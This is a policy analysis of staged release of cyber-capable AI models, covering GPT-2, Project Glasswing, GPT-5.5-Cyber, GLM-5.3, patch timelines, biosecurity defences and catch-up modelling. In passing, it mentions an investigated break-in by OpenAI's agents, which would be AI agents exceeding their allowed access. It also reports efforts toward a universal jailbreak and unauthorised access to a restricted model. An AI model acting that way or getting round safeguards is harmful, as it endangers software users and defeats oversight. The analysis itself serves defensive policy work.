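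Other results were less reassuring. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. If one article in a hundred is machine-written and the detector also mistakes 5 percent of human writing for machine writing, people will have written more than four in five of the articles it flags.

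OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat and that determined people could build such a model without its help.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Soon after the August release, a team at Brown University published the weights of its own full-size copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had replicated many of OpenAI's results. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The copy predicted text about as well as the original on most test data.

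Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to replicate, and it wasn't. They also thought large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders.

Anyone could therefore get the full-size model's abilities about six months after the announcement, and OpenAI protected nobody from them by withholding its model for about two more months. OpenAI knew that others had released larger models by then, but it kept to its plan because it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

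### What the critics of GPT-2's release concluded

Some researchers called the decision to withhold GPT-2 a sensible precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The most developed criticism came from Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang argues that society has to restrict access to the most dangerous destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them, as Photoshop did. He therefore wanted OpenAI to make GPT-2's abilities as widely known as possible.

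Zhang also expected others to replicate any such discovery within years, if not months. Zhang thought a short delay could still be useful because it would stop a quick attacker from acting before the public understood the news. But the developer should commit to a release date.

*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a defence in the same magazine, The Gradient, replied that the comparison with Photoshop was too comforting, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Even *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which set out the case for release, did not say that OpenAI should have published the model.

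Zhang's argument from awareness seems reasonable for machine-written text, but it doesn't apply to a model that breaks into computers. A hospital that knows such models exist is no safer until somebody repairs its software. This makes a head start more valuable for Mythos Preview than it was for GPT-2.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave defenders access through a new programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

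Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It had no plans to offer the model to the public, but wanted to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Claude Opus model first. Willison saw the restriction as a way to give the whole software industry time to prepare.

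On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as the first model of this class for general use. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners received the same day with the cyber safeguards lifted.

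Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. When a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods entirely, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch attackers before they do much damage.

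On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later, on 9 June, it called its new safeguards robust enough. It accepted that they would also block many harmless requests because it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could.

Anthropic soon had to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government issued an export-control directive. It later restored both, though it says Mythos 5 returned to "a set of US organizations" after the government's approval. The suspension shows that a closed release is reversible, but it also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it.

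### What happened to the head start when GPT-5.5 arrived

Anthropic estimated in April that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with cyber capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. In tests published a week after that, AISI found that it performed close to Mythos Preview.

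The public version of GPT-5.5 had strict safeguards, so its release didn't give attackers the same freedom that Glasswing's members had. But Anthropic was no longer the only company deciding which defenders could use a model of this kind. On 7 May, OpenAI opened two more levels of access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes what they allow.

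| Version | Who can use it | Cyber work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The public | Limited by strict safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Approved members | Understanding unfamiliar code, tracing which systems a flaw affects, reviewing repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Finding flaws, proving that they are exploitable, studying malware |

Even GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses requests to steal passwords or write malware. OpenAI was also helping federal agencies, state and local governments, and allied countries sign up for the programme. Anthropic moved more slowly, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in late April that the White House had urged the company not to widen access to Mythos Preview.

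GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's lead much sooner than Anthropic had expected, but it also gave defenders outside Glasswing a strong model. It probably raised the risk of a leak, since attackers could now try two companies' accounts and safeguards. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group had reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted model within days of its launch.

Some attackers were already using AI without waiting for either model. Tauschek and Lang note in *GPT-5.5-Cyber* that on 11 May, Google's threat researchers reported a previously unknown exploit that they believed a hostile group had developed with AI.

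### Trusted partners in the American order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June adds a stage of this kind to government policy. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that, under the order, models are expected to go to trusted partners after the government's own period of access, rather than straight to the public. Agencies may also offer the models to state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which have far fewer security staff than Apple or Microsoft.

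Developers have some reason to join this voluntary scheme. Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners for other companies' models.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai briefly staged the release of GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights openly. When the company announced the model on 14 August, customers could use it through Z.ai's own service, but only vetted security partners could use its sensitive exploit features. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as training continued.

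Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI governance organisation, said this was the first time, to his knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights (Reuters, quoted in eWeek). Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, arguing that an open world needs an "open shield" as well as open attack surfaces.

Two weeks is about as long as METR had to assess Claude Opus 5.5, which is enough for a round of short tests but leaves partners little time to fix what they find. The stronger safeguards mattered mostly while Z.ai ran the model itself, and Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary protection with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's Greg Brockman warned that open-weight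 models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

### Which rival ends the head start?

These cases fit a simple argument about the limits of staged release. However carefully a developer widens access, it buys at most the time until the first rival releases a similar model more widely. If *S* is the day the first defenders get access, then

head start = min(*P*, *R*, *L*) − *S*,

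where *P* is the day the developer opens the model to everyone, *R* is the day a rival does so with a comparable model, and *L* is the day of a leak or theft. For GPT-2, counting from the announcement, *R* came after about six months and *P* after nine, so the head start was six months.

How long Mythos Preview's head start lasted depends on what counts as a wider release. If any public release counts, GPT-5.5 ended it after 16 days. That seems too strict, because most attackers couldn't freely use GPT-5.5's cyber skills. The release of GLM-5.3's weights, due around 28 August, is a better end point because they come without lasting safeguards. This gives a head start of 143 days. Even that estimate may be too short, since GLM-5.3 was probably closer to GPT-5.5 than to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

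As with the evaluation window, the time available for staged release depends on when the first rival releases a model of the same ability without lasting safeguards. After that, the leader gains little by continuing to restrict its own model. Each day that rival delays gives every defender an extra day, provided that no other open-weight developer publishes first. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cyber skills, as AISI estimated, a two-week delay would lengthen that lead by 7 to 11 percent.

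Some benefits of staged release outlast the head start. Software that defenders repair during that time stays repaired after other developers catch up. Anthropic also used the nine weeks before Fable 5's release to improve its classifiers, which remained useful after GPT-5.5 came out.

### Unequal access

Only the first partners had a 143-day head start. Everyone who got access later had less time before GLM-5.3's weights were due.

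| Group | First access in 2026 | Time before 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | By 7 April | At least 143 days |
| Vetted users of GPT-5.5-Cyber | From 7 May | Up to 113 days |
| Later Glasswing partners | From 2 June | Up to 87 days |
| Business customers scanning code with Mythos 5 | 21 August | 7 days |
| Security teams in Anthropic's expanded verification programme | From 6 October | None |

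NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those that waited until the June expansion for access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, at most one for every thousand of those potential users.

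Restrictions can also hinder defenders in an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 because safeguards on American frontier models prevented it from using them for the work.

The main reply is that organisations can benefit without using the model themselves. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw in its software, everyone who installs the repair is safer, so it makes sense to give access first to those who maintain the most widely used programs. This argument is good for shared software but much weaker for a program that one water company commissioned for its own pumps.

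Anthropic has since found a way to reach more people with less risk. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes giving customers the model's results instead of access to the model. A company submits its own code and receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. Anthropic could probably have helped many more defenders by offering this in April, though it might have needed the intervening months to build the service.

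### The leader's choice of whom to protect

In April, Anthropic alone decided who would get the most capable cyber model in the world, and its launch partners were mostly large American technology firms. Those firms maintain software that billions of people use, but outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had left out an organisation with a better claim to access. A partner might also hesitate to criticise a company that could end its access.

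*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide which people and organisations get early access. Auditors would have less reason to fear losing access after publishing unflattering results, and the board could choose a wider range of users than the developer might. Anthropic has said that an independent body could be the right home for projects like Glasswing in the medium term.

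A board would need time to judge applicants, which is a drawback when the head start lasts only a few months. The board could avoid much of the delay by vetting organisations before a new model exists. The American order gives the government a say in choosing trusted partners, but the government isn't neutral either. It may prefer its own country's organisations, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic to keep access narrow.

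### Do other developers follow?

Some developers have copied staged release, though one company's decision to stage doesn't bind the others. In 2019, Hugging Face decided not to release its large GPT-2 model, and the Grover team held back its larger versions. AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator no larger than the models already public. In 2026, OpenAI put its most permissive cyber model behind an application process, and Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks.

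We can't tell how much of this was due to the first developer's example. OpenAI and Z.ai had their own reasons to be careful, and Z.ai still published its weights while Anthropic was restricting Mythos 5. A single developer that doesn't take part can also undo everyone else's restraint, as the Brown University team did with GPT-2 using about $50,000 worth of computing power. A model that can match Mythos Preview costs vastly more to develop, which means far fewer organisations would have to agree to wait.

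## How long do defences take to put in place?

Anthropic took nine weeks from announcing Claude Mythos Preview to build safeguards it trusted enough for a public release. Most other defences take longer because many organisations have to act. They must also keep working once an equally capable open-weight model appears, which AISI estimates takes about four to seven months for cyber skills.

### Safeguards in a model and defences in the world

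The developer of a closed model controls its refusals, its classifiers and who may use it. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 attack tasks from CyScenarioBench for ordinary users, 46 for vetted users with permission to do defensive work, and none for vetted users with permission to test networks by attacking them. For the last group, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

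A developer can put such measures in place alone, but they only stop people who use that developer's model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser, and neither the model nor any company hosting it refused. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but a real attacker could do the same.

Software fixes, checks on DNA orders and stocks of protective masks work no matter which AI model an attacker has, but they take far more people to put in place.

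### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A flaw stays dangerous until the people who run the program install a repaired version. For open-source software, whose code anyone can read, the repair usually comes from a maintainer, who is often a volunteer.

| Step | Who does it | Recent time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | An AI model or a researcher | Often hours or days with a capable model |
| Verification | A security firm or the maintainer | Hours of work, plus an unknown wait in a queue |
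| Fix | The maintainer | About two weeks for a serious flaw |
| Shipping | The maintainer or software company | Up to a week for Firefox and Chrome, up to a month for Windows |
| Installation | Whoever runs the software | Days for browsers that update themselves, two months or more for many organisations, years for some old devices |

The estimate of two weeks for a fix comes from Anthropic's 22 May update on Project Glasswing. It is probably too low, because it averages only finished repairs and leaves out the slow ones still in progress. By that date, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

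Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches measured how quickly organisations installed patches for software flaws on a US government list of those already being exploited. Organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of these flaws, and about 8 percent were still unfixed after a year. Flaws that aren't known to be exploited probably take longer to fix.

Suppose a fix takes 14 days, ships within another 30 and reaches half of the affected machines 55 days after that. The total is 99 days, without any time for verification. If attackers get an equivalent open-weight model after four months, or about 120 days, half of the machines will be patched in time only for flaws reported to maintainers in the first three weeks. If attackers take seven months, that reporting period grows to almost 16 weeks.

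The software industry's disclosure practices suit a slower pace. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The 90-day wait would take up three-quarters of a four-month lead.

### How many Glasswing flaws have maintainers fixed?

Companies can fix flaws in their own software very quickly. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning service that used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the service's first three weeks. Anthropic says these companies were quick because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

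Nobody has published the total number of flaws that Glasswing's partners have repaired. Anthropic says the project found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and it expects the true number to be much higher because only some partners answered its survey. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

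Open-source software is easier to track because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count. The May figures below come from the update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
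| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Over these 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate they would need almost four more years to work through the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if no new ones arrived.

The real backlog of dangerous flaws is smaller than that. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of them are false alarms. Others describe minor bugs or bugs that somebody else had already reported, and Anthropic may miss repairs that maintainers make quietly. But the backlog also leaves out flaws that Anthropic has yet to report. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those it sent through this review. It says that human checking is the slowest step, and that it hasn't had the capacity to report many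 of the confirmed flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, based on Anthropic's detailed ledger. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, had counted 202 on 8 September (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Over the same two months, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why the 217 differs from the 629. The 217 are ledger entries that Anthropic has marked "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. The higher number is the better measure of repairs, but it amounts to only one report in eight.

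VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but few attackers had a comparable model for most of this period, and the count would also be low if maintainers repaired flaws before anyone exploited them.

Maintainers have a stronger complaint about the quality of the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview and found only one minor flaw among them. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl has published, the project rejected 19, rated six as minor and has yet to assess nine. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that highly. Such ratings make it hard for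 volunteers to tell which report to read first. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send fewer reports.

KIberblick's publisher runs a small scanning project that checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. The project has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. The sample is tiny and the figures are the publisher's own, but they suggest that more careful checking before reporting saves maintainers time. AI can also help write the fixes, though The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

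One large clean-up does not remove every flaw, because each stronger model can find flaws that the last one missed. In November, months after Mozilla's record April, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). OpenAI also suggested fixes, and Mozilla has begun to ship updates.

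### Firefox: attackers can read the fixes too

Publishing a security fix can endanger users who don't have it yet. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so anyone can see a change to the code before users receive the new version. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. Attackers have long been able to work out the flaw from a published fix, but doing so took skill and time.

Anthropic's security researchers report that, in a test, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches without human help. According to The Decoder, it had the first exploit within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before the repaired Firefox 148 shipped. At that point, only Anthropic and its partners could use the model.

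By October anyone could do something similar with downloaded model weights. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could read files on the computer of someone who merely visited a web page, and cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours of the 48 allowed.

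Those costs leave out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success, although a more capable model or better instructions might have succeeded. They also told Mozilla about another flaw that the most recent attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October, which should make the attacks harder to repeat.

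Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates. If Mozilla publishes fixes at random times during the week and ships each one in the next update, a published fix waits three and a half days on average. That is much shorter than 18 days but still longer than the 12 to 48 hours that GLM-5.3 needed. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. This requires a change in working practice but no new technology, so a well-run project could make it within weeks.

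Keeping source code private only partly protects a program from attacks built from its patches. Mythos Preview built complete attacks from eight of 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70 percent of websites. In 2024 researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying, but nobody could exploit them, so the maintainers left them unfixed. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that only a small team knew about them. In 2026 researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help turn two old flaws into working attacks.

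Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that Calif then alerted the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the two spent months privately getting patches to the largest web hosts. These companies run so many sites that a few repairs protected a large part of the web. The Foundation released the patches to everyone on 21 October.

The flaws stayed secret for most of that time, but attempts to exploit them began days before the patches were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and says that widespread activity began soon after the public release. The attackers may have found the flaws independently or stolen details of them. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access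 to their sites.

The feared wave of break-ins hadn't come by the end of October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* distinguishes between attackers trying the flaws and attackers succeeding on a large scale, which some alarming headlines failed to do. In the second week, Sanabria, a security commentator, had seen successful attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of a real breach. The published attack programs apparently didn't work, and the researchers who had working ones kept them private.

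The result was therefore partly luck, since these flaws were unusually hard to exploit. The months of privacy also mattered, because if the Foundation had published its patches on the day they were ready, attackers and web hosts would have started at the same time.

Installing the updates will take far longer than the emergency did. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs the control pages of old routers, storage devices and office equipment. Many owners don't know this, and some manufacturers no longer issue updates. He advises people to repair websites first, because a device that strangers can't reach over the internet is at much lower risk. That advice is sensible for any short lead, when nobody has time to repair everything.

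The case also shows a weakness in how maintainers choose what to fix. A flaw that nobody can exploit in 2024 may be exploitable in 2026 because the tools have improved. Maintainers now have a reason to revisit bugs they once set aside, but the PHP Foundation has few people to do this. Whittaker says its bug reports are rising while its number of contributors stays about the same.

### Screening, detection and vaccines

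Biological defences have no equivalent of automatic software updates. Gene-synthesis screening is one of the quickest to operate. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and screening software compares each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins. The comparison takes minutes, and if it finds a match, staff check the customer and the intended use of the DNA.

Bringing every company into such a system takes much longer. Leading suppliers formed a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009, and the US government issued its first guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House tied screening to federal research money. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace those rules, but they missed the deadline. Where no law requires screening, a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

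Updating screening software is faster than changing the law, but it can still take months. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign known toxins in ways that screening programs missed. They kept the details private and worked with the programs' makers on a fix, which took about ten months. In *Science* in October 2025, they reported that the updated programs caught on average 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to remain harmful.

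Detection means noticing an outbreak early, for example by testing sewage for traces of viruses. Once a site is running, a laboratory can return results within days, but building a network of sites takes longer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national wastewater programme in September 2020, in the middle of a pandemic, and had a little over 400 sites 17 months later. Most such testing looks for known viruses. Reading all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unknown one, but this costs more and few places do it routinely.

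The COVID-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Moderna gave the first trial injection about nine weeks later, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published. Trials and preparations for manufacturing took up most of that time. By the end of 2021, almost two years after the sequence was published, only about half of the world's population had completed a first course.

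The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments endorsed in 2021, aims to cut the 326 days to 100. A vaccine should be ready for initial authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of scientists recognising a pandemic threat. The plan depends on preparations such as prototype vaccines for each family of viruses, trial sites ready to enrol people, and factories that can switch products. No vaccine for a new disease has yet met the target.

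A hundred days would fit into a lead of four months, but the lead starts when an AI model gains a dangerous ability, while vaccine developers can't start until they have a pathogen to work on. During the lead they can only prepare. Other protections, such as good masks and cleaner indoor air, don't require knowledge of the pathogen. Governments can buy masks ahead of time if factories have spare capacity. By March 2020, the manufacturer 3M had doubled its mask output in about two months, but it expected that doubling it again would take up to another year.

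### Using the delay to prepare

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) treats defences like these as forms of adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI ability that has already spread to a given extent. Most AI policy instead tries to influence which models developers build and how widely those models spread. The paper divides adaptation into three kinds of measure, illustrated here with a hospital that fears an AI-assisted cyberattack.

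| Kind of measure | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make a harmful use less likely | Police pursue the groups that extort hospitals |
| Defence | Stop the use from causing harm | The hospital repairs its software and separates its networks |
| Remedy | Limit the damage afterwards | Staff restore backups and can work on paper for a week |

When time is short, defences that don't depend on knowing which flaw an attacker will use deserve more attention. A hospital can't repair every program it runs in four months, and it may not control the code in its scanners. But it can make offline copies of its records and practise working without computers. It can also take measures that Anthropic recommends alongside patching, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full logs.

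Toner's "adaptation buffer" adds a time limit to this idea. She argues that any given AI ability gets cheaper over time, so a government that wants to keep it from spreading must control a few large developers at first, but would eventually have to watch everyone with an ordinary computer. She thinks such controls would become too intrusive to justify, and that the delay before an ability spreads is better used to prepare for it.

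The argument is strongest where preparation is possible and somebody is responsible for it. Mozilla had a list of flaws and the staff to fix them. A buffer does little to protect a router whose manufacturer has closed, or to get a DNA supplier to screen orders when it has no obligation to. Toner's approach also requires people to act on a warning, and organisations often treat a danger as real only after the first attack. For the extra months to be used, someone in government has to turn "models will soon be able to do this" into a list of tasks with deadlines.

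### Do open-weight models help defenders?

Hugging Face argues that defenders need open models as much as attackers do. A company that runs its own model keeps its confidential code on its own systems, and no outside developer can refuse a request or withdraw access during an emergency. Hugging Face, for example, used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. Getting vetted to use a closed model also takes time. Anthropic's tests show that permission for defensive work can still leave most of a model's attack skills blocked, including those a company might want to use against its own network.

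Critics answer that not all defenders move as fast as Hugging Face. In March 2017, Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows. The WannaCry attack used the same flaw 59 days later and disrupted at least a third of the NHS trusts in England. The health service's technical agency had told trusts to install the patch. Hospitals are slow to patch because they can't easily switch off equipment that patients depend on, some devices need the manufacturer's approval for any change, and many hospitals have few security staff. A better model for finding flaws would not have removed any of these obstacles.

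People disagree partly because they have different defenders in mind. Open weights are most useful to defenders who write software or investigate attacks, because they can act on a model's output. The release date matters more to a hospital that only installs other people's software. The hospital gets the model on the same day as an attacker, but it may need two months to use it, while the attacker may need two days.

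The events of October led Nathan Lambert, who has generally favoured open models, to ask whether he had underestimated the danger (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). He thinks the strain on emergency security teams is a sign that the system is working, as more people and money go into repairing the internet. He expects the number of discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will favour attackers or defenders overall. The known cases don't settle the question, because successful break-ins often stay hidden for months.

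### Which defences fit into four to seven months?

The times below assume that work starts immediately and continues at recent speeds. The times for backups and old equipment are rough judgments, and the times for vaccines start when the pathogen is identified.

| Defence | Time needed | Fits into 4 to 7 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a closed model | About 9 weeks for Claude Fable 5 | Yes, but they don't cover open-weight models |
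| Repair of one serious open-source flaw | About 2 weeks, sometimes much longer | Yes |
| Faster release of browser fixes | Weeks | Yes |
| Private patches for the largest web hosts | Months, in the PHP case | Probably |
| A released patch on half of organisations' machines | About 2 months | Yes |
| A released patch on nearly all machines | More than a year | No |
| All open reports from Anthropic's open-source scans | Almost 4 years at the recent rate | No |
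| Replacement of old routers and medical devices | Years | No |
| Offline backups and practice in working without computers | 1 to 6 months for one organisation | Yes |
| Update to DNA-screening software | About 10 months | No |
| Screening by every DNA supplier | Unfinished since 2009 | No |
| National wastewater monitoring | 17 months to reach 400 US sites | No |
| First human trial of a new vaccine | About 9 weeks for COVID-19 | Yes |
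| Authorised vaccine | 326 days for COVID-19, with a target of 100 | Only if the target is met |
| Vaccination of half the world | Almost 2 years for COVID-19 | No |

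## What would make the window longer or shorter?

Updating DNA-screening software took about ten months, three months longer than the upper end of AISI's estimate for cyber leads. Whether future leads will be long enough for such work depends on how fast the leader moves, how much its followers learn from it, how much computing power each side has, whether anyone still publishes model weights, and whether the leader is willing to wait.

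### When the leader stops

Suppose two developers have been improving at the same speed, one some months behind the other, and then the leader stops. In Gan's model, the follower gains *a* each month from its own research and closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* by learning from the leader. Before the halt both developers moved at the speed *a* + *δG*, so the follower's lag was

lag = *G* / (*a* + *δG*).

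After the halt, the first section's formula gives a catch-up time of ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* = *δG*/*a* compares what the follower learns from the leader with what it works out for itself. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves an expression that depends only on *u*:

catch-up time / lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

| *u* | Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | Catch-up time / lag | Catch-up time for a six-month lag |
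|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | almost none | 1.0 | 6 months |
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 | 8.3 months |
| 3.9 | 80% | 2.0 | 12 months |
| 15.8 | 94% | 3.0 | 18 months |

At *u* = 3.9, four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader. The follower loses that help as it catches up, so it covers the last stretch at about a fifth of its earlier speed. At *u* near zero, the follower gets almost no help from the leader, so it keeps its speed and needs six months to cover what the leader covered in six. A leader can therefore pause for longer without losing its lead when its rival mainly copies.

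A rival with as much computing power as the leader catches up sooner still. In Gan's fuller model, computing power grows and research capacity doubles every year. A rival six months behind, but with the leader's present computing power, can do about 1.4 times as much research as the leader could six months ago. It can make the leader's last six months of progress in 4.4 months, without any help from the leader.

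The six and twelve months are assumptions from *How to pace the US frontier*, in which the AI Futures Project judged that China was four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked backwards from those judgments to find how much the follower must be learning from the leader. If the lag is eight months instead of six, that share falls from 80 percent to 58 percent.

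In Gan's model, a follower needs a full year to catch up only if it does its own research as slowly as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. That condition looks doubtful for China. The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, puts American AI computing capacity at about ten times China's, which would give China 10 percent. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so a rival with 10 percent works at 32 percent of the leader's speed. Gan gives catch-up times of 9.1 months for a rival working at 27 percent of the leader's speed and 7.6 months for one at 42 percent. That suggests about eight and a half months for China, if the six-month lag is right.

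### Slowing down or delaying a release

A leader that slows down instead of stopping also shrinks its lead. If it advances at speed *ν*, the gap moves towards (*ν* − *a*)/*δ*. In the example from the first section, Heron's developer was gaining 2.5 points a month and had a ten-point lead over Finch's. If it slows to one point a month, the lead shrinks towards 2.5 points. Finch's developer never overtakes it at that speed, but the time Finch's developer would need to catch up if Heron's then halted falls from eight months to three and a half. A leader that slows early can stop for less time before being caught later, when its models may be more dangerous.

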